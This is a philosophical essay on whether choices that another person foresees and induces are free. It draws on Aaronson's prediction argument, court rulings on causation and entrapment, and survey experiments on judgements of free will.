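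The ability to defy a forecast cannot be enough for freedom, since the box with two lights has it. It is more plausible that freedom requires this ability, but then we need to know when someone who goes along with a forecast could have defied it.

If a friend tells Christian List that he will order something other than alcohol, he probably still will. He could order a whisky to prove her wrong, but he would have to drink it or waste it, and he may not care about proving anything. Mill's honest man will return a lost wallet even if his wife has told him he certainly will. Luke, who is agoraphobic, will stay indoors even after hearing that he will. All three predictions remain correct after the men hear them, but List is indifferent to the prediction, the honest man has a good reason to fulfil it, and Luke can't do anything else.

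Offering each man a reward for defying the forecast would help to distinguish them. For £100, List might well order the whisky. Luke would not go outside for £100 or any other reason, so we can learn something about him from his compliance with the forecast that we can't learn about List from his. The honest man might also refuse the £100, because it would be a bribe to keep someone else's wallet. To distinguish him from Luke, we would have to find out whether he would keep the wallet for a good reason, such as learning that its contents were stolen and that the police had asked him to hold on to it. But then we are testing whether each man responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza's account requires, and the forecast no longer contributes to the test.

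A forecast that fails once the person hears it is no better as evidence about whether a choice is free. Suppose a donor who believes in a charity hears that he is 99% certain to give, and refuses out of irritation. His refusal doesn't show that he would have been unfree if he had given without hearing the forecast. He would have given because he wanted the charity's work to go on. His annoyance at the forecast gave him a new reason to refuse, which had nothing to do with that work.

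What the fundraiser discloses also matters. If she says only "You are going to give", the donor learns nothing about the charity or how she writes her letters, and her statement is little more than a dare. If she says "I chose this letter because you nearly always agree to it, and you often refuse the other one", he learns something he may reasonably object to. Suppose he then asks to see the other letter, reads about this year's deficit and decides not to give. We have learned that his agreement depended on not knowing about her selection. This shows more than a refusal out of irritation would, and it gives him good reason to complain, but whether it makes his earlier gifts unfree is still the question that premise 4 raises.

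In the charity with the 90% forecast, the rate of giving falls by nearly 34 percentage points when the charity announces the figure that stays accurate after people hear it. This drop measures how much the result depended on not announcing a forecast. It doesn't show how many of the people who dropped out had learned a reason to refuse and how many only disliked being predicted. The same caution applies to the results of experiments that told people an AI had predicted their choice.

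### Aaronson's prediction machine

Aaronson holds that reliable prediction by an outside agent would threaten a person's freedom even if the agent never used the predictions. He defines compatibilism more broadly than usual, as the belief that free will can exist in a world that runs on impersonal laws, and he distinguishes two kinds. Strong compatibilists believe that a person could have free will even if someone had built a machine that predicted all her future choices, and she could check its predictions afterwards. Weak compatibilists believe only that she could have free will in a world with such laws, perhaps one in which nobody could build the machine. Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one.

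Aaronson thinks no test of behaviour could distinguish a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of her, since both would respond to every situation as she would. If copies were possible, people would face hard questions, such as whether destroying an unwanted backup of oneself would be murder. And if outsiders could in practice predict everything someone did, he finds it hard to see why we would still say she had free will, rather than admit that we now understood how she worked.

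Aaronson uses "unpredictability" to mean something stronger than chance. A radioactive atom decays at random, but he regards it as mechanistic because physicists can give exact odds. A system is free in his sense only if outsiders can't reliably put odds on what it will do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and Aaronson thinks it is probably necessary for free will, though not sufficient. So the donor would be as mechanistic as the atom in this respect under either the 60% or the 99% wording, if the figure gave the exact odds and no further knowledge could improve them.

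However, Aaronson doesn't think that ordinary persuasion comes close to this. He says that advertisers, salespeople and demagogues could not do their work if people were wholly unpredictable, and that predicting decisions with 51% accuracy would trouble no one, though 99% might. He also thinks it matters which decisions are predictable. If a machine could predict what most people would order for dinner and which socks they would wear, but regularly failed to predict their most important decisions, he suspects that their belief in their own freedom would be only slightly shaken. The fundraiser can predict one man's answers to one kind of letter, but she can predict most of his other decisions no better than anyone else can.

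Strong compatibilists answer that people could still be free even if a computer in another room predicted all their actions days in advance, as long as they chose those actions themselves. If someone unplugged a computer that was predicting Alice's actions, she would make the same choices for the same reasons. If the computer works by running a copy of her, it predicts correctly because the copy weighs her reasons as she does, so its accuracy is hardly evidence that she doesn't weigh them. Copies do raise real puzzles, but mostly about which one is Alice rather than whether she chose.

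Aaronson describes what he considers the most serious objection to his picture. In this objection, a computer program converses as well as a person and breaks ties between equally good options by using the movements of a gerbil in a box, on which nobody can put odds. By his standard, the program seems to have a capacity for freedom while it is connected to the box and to lose it when someone disconnects the box. He replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, whereas the unpredictable part of a brain may be impossible to remove without damaging the person's thinking. Scientists don't yet know whether that is true. Even if it is, it would explain why nobody can predict the person, but not why being unpredictable makes her choices more her own.

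Alice would still have good reason to fear the machine if it could also predict what she would do under every approach someone might take. Its owner could then do with all her decisions what the fundraiser does with about 40 requests in a hundred, and by the sourcehood test he might become a stronger source of them than she was.

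## Legal rulings on choices that someone else foresaw and induced

Judges regularly decide whether a person who foresaw and encouraged someone else's act is responsible for what followed. In many of these cases, the accused expected the other person's response and chose his approach accordingly, so something like the first three premises of the operator argument is true. If premise 4 were also true, the person he influenced would not have acted freely, and we would expect judges to say so.

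### Acts that break the chain

English criminal courts start from a principle that the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If a second person's free, deliberate and informed act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, the defendant normally did not cause the harm. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying, a stranger pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Only the stranger caused the forest fire, even if the first man had hoped for one.

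According to a passage quoted in Steward's *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014), the simplest case of responsibility is one where we say "he broke it" without mentioning causes. On this account, causing harm at a distance is an extension of that case, as long as the effect needs only normal conditions to complete it. When the harm also requires another person's intervention, we can no longer see it as an extension of what the first person did.

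For this purpose, an act is not free if the person acted under a serious threat, and it is not informed if he was badly mistaken about what he was doing. Courts also make exceptions for young children and people with severe mental illness. Someone who uses such a person, called an innocent agent, to commit a crime is guilty as if he had committed it himself. Innocent agency is the closest criminal law comes to the idea of operating another person like a mechanism.

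A person can use an innocent agent without foreseeing what the agent will do. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her that it was medicine. The nurse did not think the baby needed it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not foreseen the child's act.

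Foreseeing a competent adult's choice also does not make that adult an innocent agent. In *R v Latif* (1996), Shahzad handed over heroin in Pakistan to someone who turned out to be an informer, and a British customs officer carried it to England. Shahzad had expected and wanted someone to take it there. But the officer knew what he was carrying and had his own reasons for carrying it, so the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Shahzad had not caused the heroin to enter the country. Shahzad's conviction stood only because the offence also covered attempts.

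### Whether inducing a choice is causing it

Neither the stranger with the petrol nor the customs officer acted because the defendant had persuaded him. Hart and Honoré discussed persuasion separately, holding that when one person persuades, bribes or threatens another, we explain the second person's act by the reason he acted on. When we say that a spark caused an explosion, we imply that sparks generally cause explosions in similar conditions, but when we say that a man gave because a friend persuaded him, we do not imply that he would do so again in the same circumstances.

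The fundraiser makes this contrast less sharp because she does have a generalisation about her donor, who accepts the 99% wording almost every time. Steward notes that Hart and Honoré did not require causal generalisations to be free of exceptions, so a rule that holds 99 times in a hundred would be good enough. If regularity were all that distinguished sparks from reasons, her letters would cause his gifts as sparks cause explosions. Hart and Honoré could answer that he gave because last year's results mattered to him, and that this explanation would be just as true if she had written to him only once.

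The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Causing Voluntary Actions*, reprinted in his 1970 collection *Doing and Deserving*, that one person can cause another's act even when the act is fully voluntary. He also held that the more expectable human behaviour is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation. When we look for the cause of something, we usually pick out what was unusual, so we tend to take an expected response for granted and identify the act that prompted it as the cause.

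On Feinberg's view, accurate prediction strengthens the case for calling the fundraiser a cause of the gift. But it doesn't support premise 4, because he holds that one person can cause another's fully voluntary act.

Sanford Kadish, an American professor of criminal law, took the opposite view of causation in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). A man who persuades someone else to commit a robbery is guilty of it as an accomplice. Kadish argued that lawyers need separate rules for accomplices because they do not regard inducing a choice as causing it. He called anyone who acts by choice "a wild card" because, while a lighted match makes dry paper burn, a person who has heard every argument for a robbery may still decline to take part.

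Someone who agrees 99 times in a hundred does not look much like a wild card. Kadish could reply that the donor might refuse on any occasion, but the compatibilist points about Luther and the honest man suggest a better defence, that a choice can be reliable and still be up to the person making it. In any case, Kadish was identifying an assumption that makes sense of legal rules, not reporting a finding about how people decide.

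Feinberg thinks the fundraiser may cause the gift and Kadish thinks she only influences it, but on both views the donor gives voluntarily. Kadish's account also explains how courts would treat Tierney and Glick's imagined mafia boss. The assassin is guilty of murder, the boss is guilty as her accomplice, and the court doesn't need to decide which of them was the stronger source.

### The drug supplier

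A defendant can be an accomplice only if the person he helped or encouraged committed a crime. A drug user who injects himself and dies has not committed manslaughter, so his supplier cannot be an accomplice to it. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the supplier himself caused the death, even though the user chose to inject.

The House of Lords considered such a case in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. According to the evidence in *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), the victim asked Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. The victim injected himself and handed back the empty syringe. He then seemed to stop breathing, and he died before or soon after reaching hospital.

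A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, and the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The Lords had to decide when a person who supplies a drug of this kind is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely and voluntarily takes it and dies. They answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

Kennedy must have been nearly certain that the victim would use the syringe, since the victim had asked for it. The word "never" allows no exception based on how likely that was. Lord Bingham, who gave the judgment, relied on a passage by the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who said that urging someone to act may make the act very much more likely but does not cause it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. Williams did not think that raising the likelihood further would eventually turn influence into causation.

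His comparison is less convincing for a badly addicted user, whose act may be closer to the boiling of the kettle. Lord Bingham listed exceptions for people who are not fully responsible, for the vulnerable, and for cases of duress, deception and mistake. But "responsible adult" covers many people whose choices are difficult, and the Lords did not say how strong a craving must be to take someone out of that group.

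### A hidden intention

The victim in *Kennedy* knew what his supplier was doing, but the donor does not know why the fundraiser chose the letter he received. English courts have spent several years considering a case in which a man did not know why someone gave him a drink.

Benjamin Field pretended to be in a loving relationship with Peter Farquhar, who was 69, and Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour. In October 2015 Farquhar's cleaner found him dead. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) records expert evidence that Farquhar probably died from a combination of whisky and Dalmane, a prescribed sedative, in an amount consistent with a normal dose. Nobody could prove how he came to take the sedative. Field admitted making the whisky available and said he had left the bottle as a temptation and gone away. The prosecution alleged that he had stayed and drunk with Farquhar,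 intending him to die, and that a passage in Field's journal set out the plan. Field denied intending to kill him.

On either account, Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky. He liked it and said that he drank too much of it, but the medical evidence was that he was not an alcoholic, so addiction did not make him less able than other people to decide whether to drink.

The trial judge told the jury that if Field had given Farquhar the whisky in person, intending to kill him, they could find that Field had caused the death, unless Farquhar knew of that intention when he drank. In that case, Farquhar's own decision would have been the only cause. This resembles the disclosure test, with Field's intention as the fact to be disclosed. Field's lawyer argued that the jury should at least have had to decide whether Farquhar would have refused the whisky if Field had not deceived him. The judge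 asked the jury to consider only what Farquhar knew, and they convicted Field of murder in 2019.

The first appeal failed in 2021. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose companion encourages him into the water by promising to help, but secretly intends to let him drown. The swimmer agrees to something more dangerous than he realises. They said Farquhar likewise believed he was drinking with someone who loved him and would look after him.

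In April 2026 a different panel disagreed and quashed the conviction. The Court of Appeal (2026) held, according to its own summary, that Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar was doing when he drank, or stop his decision from being free, deliberate and informed. As to the whisky, Field was in much the same position as the supplier in *Kennedy*. The court also found that the trial judge had not properly directed the jury on how Farquhar came to take the sedative, or on the allegation that Field had smothered him.

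The prosecution appealed, and the issues listed in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. Later that year the five justices upheld the order for a retrial, according to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*. Lord Leggatt said that a drinker's decision can be informed whatever the supplier intends, because the supplier's intention doesn't change what the alcohol does to the drinker. Field's lawyer had argued that, on the opposite view, if Field had wanted Farquhar dead for years and had once handed him his car keys on request, a fatal road accident on that journey would have made Field a murderer.

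Lord Leggatt's point seems right about the whisky, which was equally strong whoever poured it. The judges in the first appeal still had an argument, because a drunk and sedated man's chance of surviving depends partly on whether his companion would call an ambulance. But if Farquhar was mistaken about the help available, the mistake mattered because it hid part of the danger from him. He would have been in the same danger with a well-meaning companion who had fallen asleep.

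By the same reasoning, the donor is informed if he knows what the charity does and how much he is giving, even if he does not know that the fundraiser chose his letter for its success rate. A false promise that a wealthy supporter will match his gift would be different, because he would be mistaken about what his money would achieve. The fundraiser's silence about this year's deficit is a harder case. The donor knows what he is doing, but he may not know enough to judge whether giving is worthwhile, and the rulings on heroin and whisky do not show how much such knowledge an informed choice needs.

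### Expected acts that do not excuse

Courts have sometimes held a person responsible for harm that resulted from another person's voluntary act. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. A low wall around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had fitted a pipe that carried the diesel past the wall, and the tap had no lock. In March 1995 an unknown person opened the tap, and all the diesel ran into the river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution.

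Lord Hoffmann asked whether an act of that kind is a normal and familiar fact of life or something extraordinary, not whether the company could have foreseen this particular act. Vandalism is a familiar fact of life, so a company that stores diesel beside a river remains responsible for the pollution when a vandal opens the tap. He thought a terrorist attack would probably be different. Feinberg's point about expectable behaviour similarly implies that the more ordinary the intervention is, the less it excuses the person who left the opportunity.

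Lord Hoffmann also explained that the answer to a question about causes depends on the rule being applied. If a thief takes a radio from a parked car, a court trying him will say that he caused the loss. The owner's wife, who has seen this happen several times that year, may say that the owner caused it by leaving the radio in the car. Both can be right, because the court is applying the rule against theft and she is thinking of a rule about looking after one's belongings.

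When the prosecution in *Kennedy* relied on *Empress Car*, Lord Bingham replied that the question there had been who caused the pollution, and the court had not needed to decide what caused the stranger to open the tap. This distinction also matters for the operator argument, because the company's conviction did not imply that the stranger was unfree. If the police had caught him, he could hardly have argued in his defence that vandalism is common.

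*R v Wallace* (2018) is harder to reconcile with *Kennedy*. The defendant threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen. According to the National Archives' *Wallace, R v*, the attack left him paralysed and in constant pain that his doctors could not relieve, and in 2017 Belgian doctors lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary, and had broken the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a jury could still find that she had caused his death, since he had asked to die because of what she had done to him. At the retrial the jury acquitted her of murder and convicted her of the acid attack.

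Legal scholars including Andrew Simester and Bob Sullivan have criticised the appeal ruling for departing from *Kennedy*. Perhaps the clearest difference between van Dongen and the donor is that the defendant did not persuade van Dongen of anything. She made his life unbearable, and he responded sensibly to the reasons she had left him with. One can think both that his decision was entirely his own and that she was to blame for his death, which is roughly what Feinberg's view allows.

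### Readiness before the first approach

American federal courts consider predictability more directly when a defendant claims entrapment. He can escape conviction if government agents induced him to commit a crime that he was not predisposed to commit, meaning that he was not ready to commit it before they approached him. The more confidently someone could have predicted beforehand that he would accept an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime, the weaker his defence, because his predictability counts as evidence that the crime was his own idea.

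In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informer repeatedly asked Sherman to find him drugs, saying that he was suffering because his treatment was not working. Sherman put him off several times, then gave in and supplied him. The prosecution pointed to Sherman's two earlier drug convictions, which were nine and five years old. The Supreme Court held that these did not prove he had been ready to sell when the informer approached him, especially as he had been trying to give up drugs. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that courts must distinguish "the trap for the unwary innocent and the trap for the unwary criminal".

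*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned a Nebraska farmer who had ordered two magazines containing photographs of naked boys when federal law did not forbid it. After Congress changed the law, government agencies wrote to him for 26 months in the name of invented organisations and a fictitious pen friend. Some letters asked about his sexual interests, and others presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. He ordered an illegal magazine, and officers arrested him. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the prosecution had not proved that he was predisposed to commit the crime before the government first wrote to him, and the letters could have produced his readiness to order. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, noted that agents had offered him only two chances to buy and that he had ordered both times.

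Jacobson's perfect record of accepting offers did not settle the matter, and neither does the donor's 99%. The majority asked what Jacobson would have done if agents had simply offered him the magazine. Asking the same about the donor separates the gifts he would have made in response to either letter from the roughly 40 in 100 that depended on the better one. In those 40 cases, an entrapment lawyer would say that she had done more than offer him an opportunity.

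Accurate forecasts would make that distinction harder for a jury to draw. The *Jacobson* majority thought that a defendant who promptly accepted a simple offer would probably have no entrapment defence worth putting to a jury. Suppose an agent, like the perfect predictor with ten messages, gets a prompt yes about 97% of the time from a man who would accept any one message with probability 0.3. If he says yes to her, the chance that he would also have accepted a message chosen blindly is only 0.3/0.97, or about 31%. A jury that saw only one message and his quick reply would overestimate how ready he had been.

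Predisposition is also an imperfect sign that a choice is a person's own. An addict may be ready to share drugs with anyone who asks because he cannot control his craving. He would then resemble Luke the agoraphobic more than he resembles List as his friends imagine him at a restaurant. Courts applying the test ask whether the addict was ready before the agents arrived, which need not depend on whether he could have responded to good reasons for refusing.

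A successful entrapment defence also does not mean that the defendant acted unfreely. In *Sherman*, as in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress could not have intended its laws to punish innocent people whom the government had tempted into crime. Sherman would generally have had no entrapment defence if a private acquaintance had worn him down with the same pleas. His choice would have been just as free or unfree as it was with the informer, so the difference in outcome must come from what courts think the state may do.

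English courts do not recognise entrapment as a defence, but they can stop a prosecution if the police behaved badly enough. In *R v Looseley* (2001), Lord Hoffmann said that this approach assumes guilt and is concerned only with the standards of law enforcement, so the defendant's predisposition is irrelevant. An American court could therefore acquit a man whom an English court would regard as guilty but decline to try, and neither outcome would establish whether he agreed freely.

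Judges openly rely on assumptions about free will. Lord Bingham wrote in *Kennedy* that "The criminal law generally assumes the existence of free will", and Williams said that a person's act begins a new chain of causation "within the doctrine of responsibility". Such an assumption may be good policy even if it is sometimes false, because without it anyone who had acted on skilful advice could try to blame the adviser. Legislators can also forbid a method of influence without deciding whether it makes people unfree, as the European Union has done with some manipulative AI systems.

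The rulings are still some evidence against premise 4. Judges have had strong incentives to notice if foreseeable choices were unfree, because defendants would gain a great deal by persuading them of it. Courts have excused people for youth, illness, threats and mistakes, and have refused to excuse them for being easy to predict. But they have mostly decided what an adult who agreed is responsible for, and they usually assume that he could have refused. Experiments on requests to search people's phones have tested that factual assumption.

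## Surveys of whether people see a predicted choice as free

The criminal law's assumption that adults choose freely rests on an everyday idea of freedom. Philosophers such as Mill and Zimmerman also appeal to everyday ideas, without offering survey evidence. Since about 2000, philosophers and psychologists have surveyed people about freedom, usually by giving students or paid online volunteers a short story, called a vignette, and asking whether the person in it acted freely.

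### Jill and the brain scanner

Some scientists argue that if brain activity allowed perfect prediction of people's decisions, free will would be an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether other people agree. Their first experiment used two stories about future brain scanners that allow perfect prediction. Most participants still thought the characters had free will and were responsible for their actions, except when the scientists could also manipulate the characters. The second experiment emphasised that the mind is physical, and the third replaced the scanners with mindreaders, which suggests a mind separate from the brain. The results were similar each time, so participants' answers do not seem to depend on what they think minds are made of.

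Nahmias and Thompson (2014), in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, give detailed figures for a closely related study. Participants read about Jill, who agrees to wear a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists can predict all her decisions with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making them, but they cannot alter her brain activity. On election day they predict that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

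The researchers gave this story to 147 students at Georgia State University and analysed the answers of the 122 who passed checks on whether they had read it carefully. The students rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. Of the 122, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed. Most (80%) thought that such technology could exist one day.

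Participants who saw a threat to free will tended to think that Jill's reasons had stopped mattering. About a fifth agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did when the neuroscientists predicted it, and this agreement was associated with lower ratings of free will and responsibility (a correlation of 0.59). Nahmias and Thompson call this mistake "bypassing", because it treats a person's beliefs, desires and deliberation as irrelevant to what she does. On their account, people stop holding someone responsible when they think that causes other than her reasons fully explain her behaviour. Most participants apparently thought the scanner was reading Jill's reasons.

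To separate prediction from manipulation, the researchers gave 166 people an almost identical story in which the neuroscientists can also change Jill's decisions without her noticing, and do so for one of her two votes. About 80% said she lacked free will when the neuroscientists altered her vote, so people do not call every choice free regardless of the story. Nahmias and Thompson report a similar result from Mele, who found that 73% of his participants thought people could have free will even if everything in the universe were physical, while 79% said people given a drug that made them comply would not have it.

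The vote that the neuroscientists did not alter resembles Frankfurt's example of Black, who could make Jones change his mind but never has to. About 74% said that Jill cast this vote of her own free will, compared with 91% when the neuroscientists could only predict her votes. Most people therefore agreed with Frankfurt that an unused power to intervene leaves the choice free. But some seem to have thought this power made her vote unfree, unless they were influenced by having just read that the scientists altered her other vote.

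Neither version of the story matches the fundraiser's situation. In the first, the neuroscientists make predictions but cannot act on them, so the result supports Mill's view of friends who predict one another. In the second, they change Jill's brain directly, whereas the fundraiser only chooses what the donor reads.

### Whether participants accepted the story

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, argue that participants call Jill free because they change the story in their own minds. The idea came from research on religion. In one study, people heard a story in which God answers two prayers, and later remembered him finishing one before starting the other. The story had not said so, and the same people agreed elsewhere in the study that God could do two things at once. Rose and colleagues suspected that participants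 similarly add to Jill's story their own belief that human decisions are never settled in advance.

They first repeated the original experiment with the same two stories and analysed answers from 102 American adults recruited online. Of those who read the version with prediction only, 94% said that Jill chose freely, while everyone who read the version with manipulation said that she did not. These results replicated the main finding of Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter in a different sample.

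Rose and colleagues also asked whether Jill could have acted differently. Among participants who called her predicted vote free, 69% said she could have voted for someone else after the pattern of brain activity had occurred, and 84% said she could have changed her mind on becoming aware of her decision. Among those who read about manipulation and said she was not free, the figures were only 12% and 21%. Rose and colleagues argue that if the scientists are always right, Jill cannot vote differently once the pattern has occurred. They conclude that most people who called her free had misunderstood the story.

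A participant might have meant only that Jill would have voted differently, with different brain activity, if she had chosen to. Rose and colleagues tried to rule this out in a later experiment with 68 people, using a simpler story in which Jill presses a button with her left hand. Participants rated whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the right hand. The average rating was 5.23 out of 7 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.12 when they manipulated it. This is better evidence that many people did not accept that the brain activity determined her choice.

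But an earlier experiment with the button, which analysed answers from 119 people, gives some support to the other side. Of those who read the version with prediction, 97% said that Jill chose freely. Only 24% of that group said that she could have used her right hand after the brain activity had occurred. About three-quarters therefore called her choice free while denying that she could have done otherwise at that point, which is what a compatibilist would say. Yet 62% said that she could have changed her mind when she became aware of her decision, which happens later in the story. At least 38% must have said both that she couldn't have used her right hand after the brain activity and that she could have changed her mind later, and these answers seem inconsistent if "could" meant the same thing each time.

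In the last of the six experiments, participants imagined that the universe was recreated exactly as it had been just before Jill decided, and estimated the chance that she would use her right hand this time. In the prediction version, 69% gave a figure other than 0% or 100%, as though she might use either hand, compared with 48% in the manipulation version. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the story does not rule this out, because the scientists in the recreated universe could make a different prediction and be right again.

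Rose and colleagues also think that people misread the story because they judge Jill to be free, rather than the reverse. In several experiments, people's views of what Jill could do differed between the prediction and manipulation versions, but this difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how free people thought she was. Controlling for what people thought she could do did not have the same effect on the difference in how free they thought she was. This supports the researchers' explanation, but less strongly than their other results are supported, because they randomly assigned the stories but not people's beliefs about Jill's freedom.

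If they are right, the surveys are much weaker evidence that people are compatibilists about determinism. The operator argument is less affected, because it does not require a perfect predictor. A participant who thought Jill could still surprise the neuroscientists was imagining excellent forecasters who might be wrong, as the fundraiser sometimes is. If that participant called Jill free, they were judging a case similar to the donor's, except that nobody was trying to influence Jill.

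### Foreseeing, intending and getting round someone's judgement

Other experiments do include an influencer. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) told 78 people about industrial workers who raid a village for food during a severe shortage and kill innocent people. In one version, the government has secretly caused the shortage so that the workers will attack, and in the other it has caused the shortage by accident. The workers face the same shortage in both versions and know nothing of any plan. Participants still blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with average ratings of 4.35 compared with 5.32.

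The accidental government neither intended nor foresaw the raid, so this comparison cannot show whether intention or foresight mattered. A second study, with 334 people, made the versions more alike. The government wants the workers to attack one village, Shaki, and they attack either Shaki or another village, Nobi. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked Shaki (3.89 compared with 4.27). But the government foresaw only the attack on Shaki, and its plan succeeded only in that case, so people might equally have been responding to how firmly it controlled events.

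Phillips and Shaw ruled out one simple explanation, that participants imagined a deliberate shortage put more pressure on the workers. In a further study of 300 people using four stories, participants did not rate the situation as a stronger cause of the act when someone had created it on purpose, but they agreed more strongly that the third party had made the person act (5.27 compared with 3.51). This is close to the intuition behind the operator argument, since people saw more control even though the pressure was the same. But these studies measured blame. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that philosophers usually define free will as the control a person needs to be responsible, but use "responsible" in incompatible ways. A participant might excuse the workers a little without thinking them unfree.

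Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, asked about free will directly and changed one feature of the influencer at a time. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people and the same six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, and another man falls and dies. In some versions the tourist drops a nut by accident, and in others he has planned the death. Participants rated how far the businessman exercised free will, deserved blame, was morally responsible and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo ran their tests on the average of these four ratings.

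The table gives the average free will ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the target, the businessman in this story.

| What changed about the influencer | Target's free will without the change | Target's free will with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees how his act will affect the target | 4.07 | 4.29 |
| Intends to make the target act | 5.81 | 5.34 |
| Also intends the death | 5.43 | 4.72 |
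| Uses a mind-controlling drug or similar means | 5.23 | 2.78 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment. In the first experiment the target only foresees the death, while in the others he intends it, so the figures are best compared within each row.

Foresight alone had no significant effect on the averaged ratings, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the one that would support the operator argument. But the tourist in that experiment foresees the businessman's reaction as a side effect and does not choose his action because of it. The fundraiser chooses her letter for its effect, so the second and third rows are closer to her case. In those rows, the influencer's intentions modestly lowered the target's averaged ratings, but in the third row only when the target himself intended the death.

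One version satisfies most of the operator argument's conditions. The tourist knows that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded, and he drops the nut because he wants Cedric dead. Murray and Lombrozo gave this version to two groups in consecutive experiments. On average, both groups leaned towards thinking that the businessman acted of his own free will, even though the tourist had foreseen his choice and arranged for it. Their average ratings for his free will were 4.72 and 5.23, above the midpoint of 4.

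The gap between those two groups is also a reason to be cautious about the smaller effects. On the averaged ratings, the same version scored 4.87 in one experiment and 5.42 in the next, a difference about as large as the 0.57-point effect of intending the death. Some variation is expected between separate online samples, but an effect of this size could easily look different in another group.

The drug has a much larger and more stable effect. It gives the businessman a desperate desire to kill someone, which bypasses his ordinary deliberation. His averaged rating was 3.52 in the first experiment and 3.63 in the last, which used the same version. In the stories where the businessman intended the death, only the drug or something like it brought his averaged rating below the midpoint. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that people object to manipulation mainly because of bypassing, and that determinism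 does not involve bypassing. The donor's case does not involve it either, if the fundraiser's letter gives him a truthful reason that he then weighs.

People's judgements may still depend on who or what is behind the influence, and not only on what happens inside the target. Murray and Lombrozo describe a study by the philosopher Adam Feltz in which participants held someone more responsible when a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than when a person had done so deliberately. They also describe research by Sripada, whose participants thought a man less free when an evil scientist had manipulated him into killing. The participants' judgement depended partly on whether the killing expressed the kind of person he really was, and partly on whether the scientist had distorted the information available to him. By those standards the donor's gift looks free if he cares about the charity's work,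 though the fundraiser's silence about the deficit might make it seem less so.

Murray and Lombrozo suggest that intentions matter because people who intend an outcome usually find another way when something blocks them, as Romeo does with the wall. This tendency resembles the stability that Deery and Nahmias use to identify the source of an action. The explanation may be right, but none of the seven experiments varied the influencer's ability to try again separately from his intentions. A direct test could compare two fundraisers who send the same letter and both hope for a gift, but only one of whom has other letters ready in case the first fails.

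The businessman's intentions also affected how responsible people thought the tourist was, by about as much as the tourist's intentions affected how responsible they thought the businessman was. The businessman acted after the tourist, so he cannot have controlled what the tourist did. Some of the reduction in responsibility linked to intentions may therefore be a general effect of having two people involved in a death. Bypassing, by contrast, lowered the target's ratings far more than anything the target did lowered the influencer's.

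### Free will in general and one person's choice

If people learned that fundraisers could predict almost everyone, they might lose some of their belief in free will. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, tested whether a weaker belief in free will changes how people treat one another. Some of their 1,080 online participants rewrote statements such as that brain activity determines all behaviour, while others rewrote neutral facts about topics such as the oceans. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with "I have free will" averaged 66.8 in the first group and 82.6 in the second.

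Each participant then did one of three tasks: deciding whether to take up to a dollar from someone they believed to be another participant, saying how much they blamed someone who had stolen 80 cents, or deciding whether to punish the thief by reducing his pay. The two groups behaved almost identically in all three. Some earlier studies had found that people who doubt free will cheat more and punish less, but other researchers had trouble replicating the cheating findings. According to Nautilus' *Do We Have Free Will?*, the psychologist Oliver Genschow and his colleagues examined almost 150 studies with more than 26,000 participants. The evidence does not definitely rule out such effects, according to Nautilus, but so far beliefs about free will do not seem to matter much.

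In a further experiment, Monroe and colleagues found that changing how capable of choice the wrongdoer seemed had a strong effect on blame, but they found no effect from changing people's general belief in free will. Earlier research by Monroe and Malle may explain why. When asked what it means to have free will, people mostly described being able to make a choice while reasonably free of coercion.

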